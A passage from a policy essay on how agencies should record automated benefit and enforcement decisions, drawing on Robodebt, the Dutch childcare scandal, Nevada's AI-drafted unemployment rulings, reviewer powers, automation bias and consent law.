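
The United States had a rule against acting on this kind of mismatch long before Robodebt. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, now in the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, applies when agencies compare databases to check eligibility for federal benefits. An agency may not cut, stop or finally deny a payment because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must also notify the person of its findings and give them 30 days to contest them, unless the programme has its own period.

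The Act defines independent verification as "investigation and confirmation of specific information relating to an individual". Where it applies, verification covers the amount of the income or asset, whether the person actually had access to it, and when they had it. Robodebt lacked the last of these. An official would have had to find out which fortnights the invented claimant's A$26,000 belonged to, and it would be hard to count an unanswered letter as meeting the definition.

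Congress added an exception in 1990. Each agency that takes part in matching has a Data Integrity Board of senior officials. The board can waive independent verification if the information is limited to the person's identity and the amount of benefit the source agency paid, and if there is a high degree of confidence that it is accurate. This is sensible enough, since an agency ought to know what it paid, but the exception would not cover an estimate of someone's wages. An agency can also act sooner if waiting might threaten public health or safety.

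Another part of the Act normally requires agencies to have a written agreement before they match records, including procedures for verifying the results. According to the Federal Register (2025), the Treasury Secretary authorised a four-year waiver of this requirement in September 2025 for a class of matches meant to prevent improper payments. The duty to verify is in a separate subsection and appears to still apply. But without an agreement, a reviewer may have no document showing how the agency was supposed to verify a match, which makes the individual record more important. That record should identify who checked the match, what they consulted and when, or else identify the board decision that made checking unnecessary.

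### Risk scores and the Dutch childcare scandal

Robodebt calculated its averages from each person's own earnings, but a statistical prediction also depends on patterns in data about other people. Childcare benefit in the Netherlands is a means-tested subsidy for daycare. During much of the 2010s, the country's tax authority relied on a self-learning algorithm to pick out claims that might be fraudulent. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone writes in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning* that the system gave higher risk scores to families with certain characteristics, including dual nationality. Civil servants reviewed the flagged claims but had no information about why a score was high. The authority wrongly accused more than 26,000 families. This figure is not the algorithm's error rate, because an accusation could have had other causes as well.

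A family's second nationality was presumably an accurate, sourced fact. The suspicion of fraud was an inference, and the civil servants could not see how the system had got from that fact to the suspicion. They could not tell whether a score was based on a suspicious invoice or on the family's nationality.

Cofone argues in a journal article due in 2026 that AI does not relieve courts and agencies of the duty to defend the reasoning behind their decisions, although it sometimes makes the duty harder to satisfy. If he is right, an agency defending an accusation has to do more than point to the score. It has to explain why the factors that raised the score are acceptable grounds for suspecting this family, and dual nationality is not an acceptable ground.

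An agency can defend using an unexplained score to choose claims for closer review only if the reviewer then decides on other evidence. Agencies cannot check everyone, and selecting a claim for review is not the same as rejecting it. An agency might add that inspectors have always chosen cases partly on hunches they could not fully explain. But a civil servant who knows that the computer flagged a family, without knowing why, will find it hard to set the suspicion aside, and the family cannot rebut it. Selection can also be unfair in itself if the same group is chosen every time.

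Knowing a risk score doesn't help a person much in challenging it. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), which draws on 168 legal cases, gives the example of someone who learns that their score was 0.73. They have an explanation of sorts, but they cannot verify the number, test alternatives or produce evidence against it. To do that, they would need the inputs and, ideally, a way to see how correcting a wrong input would change the score.

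Error rates also belong in the record, but an overall rate can mislead. Carney reports that tools for predicting long-term unemployment do much better than chance, but still misclassify some people and do not identify why anyone is at risk. In a study of the tool used in Flanders, jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classified as high risk. A false high-risk label may do little harm if it leads to optional training, but much more if it leads to compulsory work and the threat of losing benefits. In Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia, caseworkers use the tool as an aid and make the final decision, so they can correct a wrong label.

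### How an inference becomes a fact

Inferences are often no longer marked as inferences once they are copied from one file to another. The invented claimant's employer reports her total income for the year. Centrelink's software converts that total into a fortnightly income and uses it to calculate a debt. If Centrelink passes the debt to a private collector, the collector's file may hold little more than her name and the sum of A$5,200. Even if everyone copied the previous entry accurately, the collector has no way to know that the sum depends on an assumption about when she worked.

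Governments encourage this kind of reuse under the "once only" principle, which holds that people should not have to give the state the same information repeatedly. Schartum's *From Facts to Decision Data* describes two ways agencies do this in Norway and Sweden. An agency can reuse the facts behind an earlier decision, or it can use the decision itself as an input, as when a tax office uses the amount of unemployment benefit that another agency has granted. Schartum adds that terms such as "income" must have the same meaning in both agencies' laws. Robodebt failed this condition because the tax office and Centrelink measured income over different periods.

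Schartum considers the result of a formal decision more stable and reliable than the facts that went into it, because the result is legally binding. That is true of his example, citizenship, since a person becomes a citizen when the immigration authority decides so. A debt for overpaid benefit is different, because sending someone a notice does not make it true that they were overpaid. When a record uses another agency's decision as an input, it should therefore show whether the decision created a status or only recorded what the agency believed about a past event.

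Software can also force an inference at the start. Schartum notes that a human caseworker can stay in doubt about, for example, whether a man supports his late wife's 17-year-old son, who has his own income and is rarely home. A program that accepts only "yes" or "no" cannot record that doubt. Whichever answer the caseworker enters, the next agency will receive it as a fact. The remedy is to allow "not known" as an answer and send those cases to a person.

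Legal doubts disappeared from the Australian government's documents in much the same way. In late 2014, according to royal commission findings that Justice Beach quoted, in-house lawyers at the social services department advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A February 2015 briefing for ministers still mentioned that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal drafted for Cabinet by early March did not mention legal risk or averaging, and it falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

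The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the departments document the assumptions and data sources behind such budget measures and properly document every step of their data-matching programmes. This would help officials and auditors who examine a scheme as a whole, but it would not label the averaged income in one person's file as inferred. That requires each inferred result to keep a link to its inputs wherever it goes, and existing standards such as the W3C PROV provenance model can express these links. If the tax office corrected the dates of the invented claimant's job, Centrelink could use the same links to find every result that depended on them.

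### Generated summaries

Doubt can now also be lost when agencies use language models to summarise calls, structure case notes and draft reports. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, Karl Hopkins argues that this is more than the clerical help agencies often take it to be, because a case summary determines what the next reader regards as relevant and settled. Hopkins has worked in British policing, investigations and safeguarding for more than 17 years, and in his experience people decide from whatever somebody has already selected and put in order. Once a summary is on file, he says, the next reviewer tends to start from it instead of the original.

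Hopkins is at least as worried about subtle distortions in summaries as about invented facts, which are the focus of much of the concern about language models. A plausible summary with no outright error can still turn hesitation into confident administrative prose or merge two people's accounts into one. Suppose the hypothetical claimant tells a caseworker on the phone that she thinks she finished work around Christmas, though it might have been a bit later, and she would have to look at her payslips. The summary reads "Employment ended in December." That is a fair guess, but if she worked one more fortnight after her benefit began, she could owe up to A$900. A later official may read the summary as proof that she gave a definite date and got it wrong, and could easily go on to accuse her of lying.

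When staff fix a bad draft, the file usually looks the same as if the draft had been good, so an agency can believe that its tool is reliable when its staff are repairing the output. Hopkins proposes that agencies keep the original material and the unedited draft, show what reviewers changed, and link important statements to the place in the source that supports them. He also suggests they log serious corrections as "near misses" and measure how often staff have to restore missing context.

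He is arguing from experience and gives no error rates for government summaries. The nearest evidence he cites is a 2025 study in which doctors who used AI to draft consultation notes had largely negative views of the notes' accuracy and style. Newer models may do better, and tired officials also write bad summaries. But an agency that kept its drafts could measure the problem and compare the tool with its own staff.

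### Where to draw the line

Someone could object that this division is naive because every fact involves some inference. An employer calculates a payslip by multiplying hours by a rate. A tax total is a sum of payslips, and deciding whether an item counts as "income" takes legal interpretation. Schartum himself uses "fact" broadly enough to include an official's assessment that something is justified. Tracing every statement back to raw observation would take agencies too long to be practical.

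The objection is correct about facts in general, but "sourced" means only that the statement came from somewhere a reader can look, not that the source was right. "The employer reported that she quit" is a sourced fact even if the employer was mistaken, whereas "she quit" is a finding that someone had to make.

Staff could check whether a reader can find the same statement in the source, about the same person and period. If so, it is a sourced fact. If reaching it took any further step, it is an inferred result, and the record should show that step. The A$26,000 is therefore a sourced fact, and the A$1,000 is an inferred result.

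Many inferred results are harmless, and treating them all with suspicion would waste time. Working out a person's age from her date of birth is an inference, but if the date is right, so is the age. Averages, matches, risk scores and summaries are different, because they can be false even when every source is correct. An agency should find supporting evidence for these results before it acts against someone. The Australian declarations and the American verification rule both come close to this for income data. An agency can reasonably accept more risk when the outcome favours the person, as when it grants a benefit automatically.

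Staff will still disagree about some entries. One caseworker may label the total of six payslips a sourced fact and another a calculated value. This hardly matters as long as the payslips are attached, because anyone can add them up again. Human findings are harder to check. An official who believes a claimant over her former employer may have little to record except what each of them said and why one account seemed more convincing. A reviewer can disagree with that conclusion only if the official has recorded it as a judgment.

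## Recording whether a reviewer can substitute the decision

"Human review" can mean that someone has the power to replace a decision, or only that someone may read it. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer who advises on AI governance, complains in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* that people discussing oversight too often consider only whether a reviewer exists, not what authority the reviewer has. A determination record should state exactly what power the reviewer has, so that the person affected knows what to ask for.

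### From reading a decision to replacing it

| Power | What the reviewer can do | What happens to the original decision |
|---|---|---|
| View | Read the decision and the file | It stands |
| Comment | Put an objection or a recommendation on file | It stands unless the decision-maker chooses to change it |
| Return for correction | Ask the author to fix an error, usually before the decision goes out | It waits for the correction |
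| Set aside | Cancel it | It no longer has effect, and nothing replaces it |
| Send back | Cancel it and tell the agency to decide again | The agency makes a new decision, perhaps with the same outcome |
| Vary | Change part of it, such as an amount or a date | The rest stands |
| Substitute | Put a different decision in its place | The new decision takes effect |
| Decide afresh | Consider the whole case again, without deferring to the earlier findings | It depends which of the other powers the reviewer has |

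The power to decide afresh concerns what the reviewer may consider, while the other powers concern what the reviewer may do about the decision. A reviewer can have one kind of power without the other. The NSW Ombudsman could investigate all of Revenue NSW's garnishee system but could only recommend changes. Other reviewers can reverse a decision but must rely on the evidence already on file. The record therefore needs separate entries for the remedies available and the evidence the reviewer can consider.

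### Tribunals, ministers and disability judges

Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced an older tribunal in October 2024, has most of the powers in the table. Under its Act, it can use the original decision-maker's powers to affirm or vary an agency's decision, or to set it aside and either substitute its own or send the matter back. A person who wins a substituted decision does not have to wait for the agency to decide again. But the win applies only to that case, so Robodebt's income averaging could continue after people had won against it at the older tribunal.

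Some Australian laws also let an official replace a computer's decision without an appeal. Section 495B of the Migration Act, for example, lets the minister substitute a new decision for certain decisions made by a computer program, but only if the new one is more favourable to the applicant. A record that just said "the minister can substitute" would therefore be misleading.

Substitution inside an agency also complicates later review. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells agencies to consider whether a substituted decision is itself open to merits review, and how it fits with any duty the same official has to review decisions personally. Suppose a program refuses a permit on Monday, and on Friday an official replaces that decision with a refusal for a different reason. The applicant needs to know which refusal she can appeal and the deadline for doing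 so. The record should keep both decisions and link them, because overwriting the first would also erase the evidence of the software's mistake.

In US disability cases, later reviewers have less power to find facts. An administrative law judge at the Social Security Administration holds a hearing, takes new evidence and makes a new decision without being bound by the examiner's findings. A federal court can then affirm, modify or reverse the agency's final decision, but it must accept factual findings supported by substantial evidence, and it often sends a flawed case back. If the agency's software steered the examiner away from a relevant argument, the claimant can still raise it with the administrative law judge, but it may be too late to raise it in court.

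A decision can also fail to apply the legal standard even when the evidence contains no errors. In *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) give the example of "medical necessity". A program might assess this with a fixed list of factors, but the law may allow a person to show it in other ways. The paper says that any right to contest a decision must include a right to put those other factors to the reviewer. A reviewer who can substitute the outcome but can only re-score the same list cannot consider them, and so has less power than it seems.

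### Nevada's AI-drafted rulings

In Nevada's project, a referee has full power to replace the agency's decision, but the software writes the first draft of the ruling.

Nevada's unemployment system was overwhelmed in 2020. The state depends heavily on tourism, and weekly claims rose from about 20,000 to 200,000. More than 40,000 appeals piled up. In September 2023 the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation began working with Google on a faster process, and state officials approved a contract in August 2024.

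Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes the design. The system runs on Vertex AI, the same Google platform as Michigan's food-assistance tool. The department did not plan to train a new model. Instead, an existing model would look up passages in a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and use them to analyse the case in front of it. The steps are as follows:

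1. A referee holds the hearing by video, and both sides present evidence.
2. The system receives a transcript and the documents.
3. It drafts a ruling on whether to approve, deny or modify the claim.
4. The referee checks the draft. If she agrees, she signs and issues it.
5. If she disagrees, she revises the draft, and the department investigates the discrepancy.

The promised saving was nearly three hours per ruling. An employee took three hours on average to review a hearing and write the ruling, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*, and the AI could produce one within five minutes. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), Carl Stanfield, the department's chief information officer, later put the time at two minutes for the draft and another three to five for the referee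 to check it.

Five minutes is very little time to review a complicated case. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours, which at 150 spoken words a minute produces a transcript of about 45,000 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute would get through 1,250 of them in five minutes. Stanfield answers that the referees were at the hearing and know what they are looking for. This is a useful safeguard that the staff who approved Revenue NSW's garnishee orders lacked. But memory is least reliable for small details in a long hearing, and a referee may need to go back to the transcript to notice that the draft has left one out. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings would come only "if the review is very cursory".

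The department has since given a longer estimate. In March 2026 a spokesperson said human review could add 10 to 30 minutes (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, The Nevada Independent). With five minutes for the draft, a ruling would take 15 to 35 minutes. That is still far less than three hours, but the department also said the simplest rulings take only 10 minutes without AI, so the new process would be slower for those.

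### Has it started?

Accounts of the project's progress conflict. In May 2025 Stanfield spoke as though referees were already using the tool, and Route Fifty credited it with helping the state catch up on its backlog. In its award entry, *Transforming Public Service* (2025), the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation wrote that the tool had cut decision times by up to 75 percent. The department also cited "external validation from the Department of Justice", which is odd because the Department of Labor oversees state unemployment programmes.

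Yet in March 2026 the department was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start using it "in the coming weeks". Disappointing accuracy had delayed it, because in tests the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to gather information from all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed. The tool also cannot have caused most of the fall in the backlog, which was already below 5,000 cases by September 2024. The 75 percent figure was probably a projection or a test result, and other agencies should not treat it as evidence from live appeals.

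By then the department had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million. In September 2026, Route Fifty's *Nevada lawmakers propose oversight for state, local agencies using AI* (2026) included the department among agencies that had implemented AI, but it remains unclear whether the appeals tool is drafting rulings in live cases. State senator Dina Neal objects that claimants do not have to consent to the AI process, and she is seeking an oversight law in the session that begins in February 2027.

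The contract required a 90 percent success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the AI's decision correct. The state wants a somewhat higher rate. It is hard to know whether 90 percent is good without knowing how often two experienced referees would disagree, which might be one appeal in ten or one in fifty. Amy Perez, who worked on unemployment modernisation for Colorado and the federal government, told Gizmodo that agencies should deploy such tools only if they have shown them to be at least as good as a human. To show this, Nevada would have to measure its referees too.

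### Why the referee's check matters so much

Under the unemployment law published by the Nevada Legislature (2026), a person normally has 11 days to appeal the agency's decision to a referee. The referee must develop the facts, can consider issues not raised in the appeal, and then affirms, modifies or reverses the decision.

The next stage is a Board of Review, which Gizmodo's account leaves out. The board can also affirm, modify or reverse, and it can take new evidence or rely on the existing evidence. It must hear an appeal if the referee changed the agency's decision, but it can decline if the referee upheld it.

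The last stage is a district court, which considers only questions of law. It must accept the board's findings of fact if evidence supports them and there was no fraud. In a case reproduced by FindLaw, the referee dismissed the appeal of a claimant named Ost after he missed his hearing. Ost argued that the district court should have looked at more facts about his claim, but the appeal court held that the district court could consider only questions of law.

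Suppose the agency refuses a claimant because her former employer accuses her of misconduct. She appeals, the AI drafts a ruling against her, and the referee signs it. The board can decline her case, and a court will not reweigh the evidence. The referee's check may therefore be the last time that anyone with authority to decide the facts has to look at her case. If the referee had ruled for her, her employer could have required the board to hear the case.

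Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, worries that a court may be unable to overturn a ruling that relies on a fact the AI made up. The law gives some protection. If the draft refers to testimony that no witness gave, no evidence supports the finding, and a court can reject it once someone has compared the ruling with the transcript.

Subtler mistakes are more likely to survive court review. Suppose the employer testified that the claimant walked out, and the claimant testified that he sent her home. If the draft adopts his version based on a misreading of her testimony, his testimony still supports the finding. A court would have to accept it, even though a referee who had written the ruling herself might have believed the claimant.

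Nevada's record-keeping rules make this harder to discover. Unless someone seeks further review, the state can destroy the hearing record six months after it sends out the ruling, and it does not have to transcribe the testimony. The AI process could help because it needs a transcript of every hearing, but the department would have to keep the transcript, the draft and the signed ruling together for longer than six months.

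### Whether reviewers use their power

A reviewer who can change a draft may still not do it. People tend to rely too much on a computer's advice even when other evidence should warn them against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. In *Rethinking the Loop*, a report on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) summarise research in which people struggled to judge how accurate an algorithm's advice was, even after training. People working with an algorithm did not necessarily make better decisions than people working alone. They acknowledge that little research exists on what oversight should look like in benefits work.

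The evidence for automation bias among officials is more mixed than that summary suggests. One of the works it cites, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants in all three followed the same advice no more closely when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In the second, they were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being decided on, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. This pattern did not appear in the third, whose participants were civil servants, perhaps because the childcare benefit scandal had recently made Dutch officials wary.

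These results aren't very reassuring for Nevada. They suggest that people treat a computer's advice about as they would an expert's, but Nevada's referees used to write their rulings with no adviser at all, and the tool now gives them a finished ruling. That could influence a referee a great deal, even if a ruling drafted by a human colleague would have influenced her just as much.

The order of the steps also matters. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Ujué Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants in a simulated process and showed them an AI's opinion either before or after they made up their own minds. Wrong advice made their judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it first. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies experiment with the order. Nevada could ask each referee to enter a provisional outcome at the end of the hearing, before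 the draft appears. This would take about a minute and show how often the draft changed the referee's mind.

Few figures exist on how often officials overrule software in live cases. One comes from Poland, where from 2014 job centres used a computer-scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the profile, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil liberties group, reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* that clerks did so in fewer than one case in 100. On its own, this number could mean that the profiles were nearly always right or that the clerks hardly ever questioned them.

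Clerks may have good reason to go along with software because agreeing is often less work. In Nevada's design, a referee who agrees with the draft only has to sign it. A referee who disagrees has to rewrite it, and then the department investigates why she and the AI differed. These inquiries are a sensible way to find faults in the tool. But if the department investigates only disagreements, a tired referee with a full calendar can avoid both the rewrite and the inquiry by signing. The department could remove the second incentive by also investigating a random sample of the rulings that referees signed unchanged.

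Limits on a reviewer's power can also make disagreement difficult. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban ask whether staff who review a recommended level of home care can choose any other level, or can only adjust it by a certain margin. If the tool recommends 20 hours a week and the margin is 10 percent, a nurse who thinks the patient needs 40 hours can approve at most 22. The file would show that the nurse reviewed the recommendation and increased it, but not that she thought the patient needed 40 hours, unless the agency recorded the margin and let her enter the figure she would have chosen.

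### The option that ICE removed

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports immigrants, uses the Risk Classification Assessment to recommend what should happen to people in its custody. The tool could once recommend release, but ICE removed that option from the software. According to Tech Policy Press, one study estimated that the change cut releases by half. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the study separated the effect of the software change from anything else that was making ICE stricter at the time.

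If the estimate is right, ICE changed thousands of outcomes without amending a regulation or openly taking away any officer's discretion. Releases did not fall to zero, so officers evidently could still release people. But they had to do it without a recommendation to support them, and an officer who releases someone against the tool's advice may expect to be blamed if it goes wrong.

An ordinary override rate could easily hide a change like this. In a hypothetical example, the old tool recommends release for 40 of 100 people in custody, and officers follow every recommendation. The new version recommends detention for all 100, and officers release 20 anyway. The override rate rises from zero to 20 percent, so the officers look more independent, although half as many people are released. This is why the record has to list the options the software could have recommended. An auditor could then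 see that "release" was no longer an option, and from what date.

The law may allow an official to approve, refuse, approve in part or ask for more evidence, but if the form has buttons only for "approve" and "refuse", the official has to work around the software to do anything else. The record should include both the official's legal powers and the options on the screen, because an auditor would want to find any difference between them.

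### Seven fields for a review

These examples lead to seven fields. The table fills them in for a Nevada appeal, using the process that the department has described.

| Field | What it holds | A Nevada appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The person or office, and any part they had in the original decision | The appeals referee who held the hearing |
| Powers held | The remedies available, any limits on them, and whether the reviewer can take new evidence | Affirm, modify or reverse; can take new evidence |
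| Evidence seen | What the reviewer heard or opened, and whether this was before or after seeing the software's output | The live hearing; whichever documents and parts of the transcript the referee opened afterwards |
| Options offered | What the software could recommend and what the reviewer's screen allowed | Approve, deny or modify; sign the draft or revise it |
| Time spent | Time with the case before and after the software's output appeared | The length of the hearing; then perhaps 3 to 30 minutes with the draft |
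| Result | What happened to the agency's decision, and separately what happened to the software's recommendation | For example, agency reversed and draft signed unchanged |
| Reasons | Why the reviewer agreed or disagreed with the recommendation | One or two sentences on the disputed point |

The result field needs two parts because, when an AI drafts the rulings, "reversed" could mean that the referee reversed the agency or that she rejected the AI's draft. A referee can reverse the agency by signing the AI's draft, or uphold the agency by rejecting the draft. If Nevada published only how often its referees reversed the agency, a high rate could look like independent judgment even if no referee had ever changed a word of the AI's drafts.

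The time a referee spends on a draft is the easiest field to collect and the easiest to misuse. The recorded time can be long because the referee left the screen open over lunch, and an experienced referee may need only two minutes for a claimant who plainly missed a deadline. Agencies should not discipline anyone over a single figure, but the times are informative across hundreds of cases. If a referee spends four minutes on every draft, whether the hearing lasted 20 minutes or five hours, she is probably not going back to the transcript.

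The reasons field is the most demanding because reviewers must fill it in even when they agree with the software. A tool that requires reasons only for disagreement makes disagreeing more work than agreeing. It also leaves the file nearly empty in the cases that matter most to the person affected, where the software was wrong and the reviewer let it through. Many agencies will still want to require reasons only for disagreement, since agreement is the normal outcome and the software has already given reasons. But the Digital Transformation Agency's *Accountability*, guidance for Australian government bodies, asks them to consider what records they will keep of a decision-maker's reasoning wherever a decision requires discretion or judgment, which includes decisions to agree with the software.

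A reviewer's reason for agreeing with the model's draft can be short. For example, "I believed the employer because his account matched the text messages" identifies the dispute and the evidence that settled it. A reason like this might take a minute to write, and it gives the claimant something to challenge. The reviewer has to write it herself because a model can produce a plausible reason for agreeing with its own draft.

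### Will it just be more boxes to tick?

One objection is that a reviewer who would sign a bad draft will fill in seven fields just as mechanically. She can open every document without reading it, wait before clicking, and paste the same sentence into every file. The agency would then have impressive evidence of a review that barely took place, which could be worse than no evidence because a court or an auditor might believe it. Adam Samaha's doubts about "thoughtfulness audits", quoted by Pasquale, apply here too. Even random audits cost money, and the people with the power to impose such checks don't always ask for them.

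The objection is right about any single record, but an agency can also check how reviewers perform across many cases. The simplest check compares how often reviewers overrule the software with how often the software is wrong. If drafts are wrong at a rate *e* and reviewers change them at a rate *o*, then the share of issued rulings that are wrong is at least *e* − *o*, even if every change is correct. Suppose that Nevada's drafts were wrong 10 percent of the time, the most its contract allows, and that referees changed 2 percent of all drafts. At least 8 percent of all rulings would then be wrong. This estimate depends on an accurate error rate, which the state would have to keep measuring as the tool changes.

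Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that senior staff investigate any sudden drop in the rate of overruling. The tool may have improved, or a new productivity target may have left reviewers no time to disagree. The time field would help tell these explanations apart.

Reversals on appeal provide a second check. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, because a high rate may point to a flaw in the system. A low rate is weaker evidence that the system works, because many people never appeal, and in Nevada the board can decline to hear a case in which the referee agreed with the agency. An error that the agency, the AI and the referee all made would probably never show up in the reversal rate.

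The agency can check those cases by drawing a random sample of rulings that referees signed unchanged and having a second referee decide them again. The second referee listens to the recording of each hearing and reads the documents, without seeing the draft or the first ruling. Since referees also disagree with each other, the agency does the same for a sample of rulings that referees wrote without AI, as a comparison.

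Suppose each sample has 400 cases, and the second referee reaches a different outcome in 12 percent of the AI-drafted cases and 7 percent of the others. The gap is 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. If the two samples contained similar kinds of cases, that would be reasonable evidence that the drafts were leading referees to outcomes they would not otherwise have reached. It wouldn't show which referee was right in any one case, so a panel might have to look at the disagreements.

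At three hours each, 800 re-decisions would take 2,400 hours, more than a year's work for one referee. An agency could start with a smaller sample, which would detect only large gaps, or concentrate on cases where the two sides gave conflicting accounts. Nevada's tests also produced drafts that cited the wrong law or overlooked documents. For a quicker check, the department could mix some of these into a training exercise and count how many its referees catch.

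## The consent record

State senator Dina Neal objected to Nevada's appeals tool because the state can use it without claimants' consent. If the state started asking for consent, the answers would be hard to interpret because agencies use "consent" to mean at least three different things.

### Three things called consent

One kind of consent is permission to collect or share data. The US Social Security Administration (SSA) runs a service that lets banks check a customer's Social Security number. SSA's *Guide to eCBSV Written Consent* defines written consent as the number holder's permission for SSA to disclose the result of that check. A customer who gives this permission has not agreed to let the bank's software decide on her loan.

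Agreement to let software make the decision is much rarer. England and Wales have had a clear example since November 2023, in section 16G of the Magistrates' Courts Act (*Part I Criminal Jurisdiction and Procedure* (2023)). A defendant charged with certain minor offences can receive an electronic offer of automatic conviction. To accept, she must plead guilty and agree to both the conviction and the penalty. She is then convicted without a hearing, as the law reform charity JUSTICE explains in *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure* (2022). The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes the Ministry of Justice as saying that the option is only for adults who offer no mitigating circumstances, and that defendants can still put such circumstances to a magistrate. The agreement is therefore a real choice, because a defendant who refuses has her case decided by a human. But a defendant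 who doesn't realise that her circumstances count as mitigation could give up a valuable chance to put them to a magistrate.

The third kind is acknowledgement of a notice, which is evidence that the agency told someone something. Hyon Pak's agreement to receive Michigan's letters electronically was closest to this. It settled where the agency would send its notices, but did not authorise a program to find that he had committed fraud.

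The consent record needs separate entries for permission to share data, acknowledgement of a notice, and agreement to an automated decision, because each has a different effect and ends in a different way. A claimant can withdraw permission to share her payslips, for example, but she cannot undo having read a notice. In most determination records, the entry for agreement to an automated decision would be empty. If an agency instead stores one click on "I have read and agree" as all three, it may later claim that the claimant accepted an automated decision she had never thought about.

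### Why consent rarely authorises the decision

Under Article 7(1) of the GDPR, an organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. According to Recital 42, part of the law's explanatory preamble, the person should at least know who is using the data and for what purposes, and consent is not free if they cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under Recital 43, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly when the organisation is a public authority, and should not then serve as the legal ground.

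People who need a benefit usually have less power than the agency that provides it. The Louisiana Department of Health's *Medicaid Work Requirements* says that members of Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, could lose their coverage if they don't respond to the department's requests, "even if the member is still eligible". The GDPR does not apply in Louisiana, but the same imbalance exists there between members and the department.

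Denmark faced this problem when its municipalities used a tool called Asta to profile unemployed people. In May 2022 the Danish data protection authority said in *Udtalelse vedrørende kommuners hjemmel* (2022) that the municipalities' legal basis was the GDPR's provision on public tasks, which requires support in national law. Asta closed, and a member of parliament later said this was because jobseekers' consent could not count as voluntary, in a question reproduced in Digitaliseringsministeriet's *Svar på spørgsmål fra Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen (SF) stillet den 12. maj 2023* (2023).

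The effects spread beyond Asta. Küçüksu and Olsen, writing in the Danish journal *Politica*, describe a "digital graveyard" of publicly funded AI systems that agencies shelved before using them. Some municipalities shut down their systems for fear of breaking the rules. On 1 February 2026, new rules gave municipalities a legal basis for using AI in employment services, according to *Ny AI-hjemmel til kommunernes behandling af personoplysninger i beskæftigelsesindsatsen*, a presentation by KL, the municipalities' association. Jobseekers may have lost a formal right to refuse, but it was never clear that they could safely use it. In exchange, they got a published rule that a court or parliament can examine.

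Explicit consent is one of the exceptions to the ban on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR. "Explicit" means that the person directly agrees to the particular automated decision. Even after consenting, she keeps the right to have a human intervene, to give her side and to contest the decision.

But her agreement cannot give an agency a power that the legislature withheld. Even if everyone with an unpaid fine in New South Wales had clicked "I agree" to automatic garnishee orders, the Fines Act would still have required an authorised person to be satisfied that the Act permitted enforcement.

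The determination record should always state the legal basis for the decision and for each use of data. It should include a consent entry only where consent made a difference, which the agency can test by considering what it would have done if the person had refused. If it would have obtained the same data and decided in the same way, it should cite the statute and leave the consent entry out. It should include the entry if refusing would have, for example, kept the person's payslips out of the file or sent the case to a human.

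Australian agencies must get a person's express consent before they check her identity documents through a national service, according to IDMatch's *Consent obligations for government users*. She can really refuse only if the agency accepts another way of proving who she is, so the record should state what the alternative was.

An agency that can rely on a statute might still want to ask for consent, as a courtesy or as a legal backup. This would mislead people, because if someone withdrew her consent, the agency would carry on as before under the statute. The agency could instead tell people about the statute at the start.

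### Australia's draft standard

On 31 August 2026 the Australian government published a draft privacy law that would define consent more strictly. The consultation closed on 18 September, and the draft was still subject to further government consideration. Under the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026), consent could be express or implied but would have to meet five conditions. The consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform* (2026), explains them:

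- **Voluntary:** the person has a genuine opportunity to refuse. Asking her to accept several uses of her data with one click would probably fail.
- **Informed:** she knows enough to understand what follows from agreeing or refusing.
- **Current:** the consent fits the present circumstances, and she has not withdrawn it. There is no fixed expiry date.
- **Specific:** it does not cover undefined future uses.
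- **Unambiguous:** her choice is clear, which a pre-ticked box would probably not show.

To prove all this, an agency would need to keep the screen the person saw as well as the time she clicked.

The same bill would make consent unnecessary in many government cases. Agencies would generally need consent to collect sensitive information, such as health data or a criminal record. They would not need it if a law required or authorised the collection, or if the information was strictly necessary to provide a service the person had requested. A disability benefit agency could often rely on one of these exceptions to collect medical records.

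The bill would also drop the express requirement for consent to unexpected or unrelated uses of data an agency already holds. Instead, the use would have to be "fair and reasonable", judged partly by whether the person had a genuine choice. The department says that "take it or leave it" terms do not offer a genuine choice, but that other factors may matter more for essential services. A benefits agency would therefore find valid consent harder to obtain but would need it less often.

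### A format for recording consent

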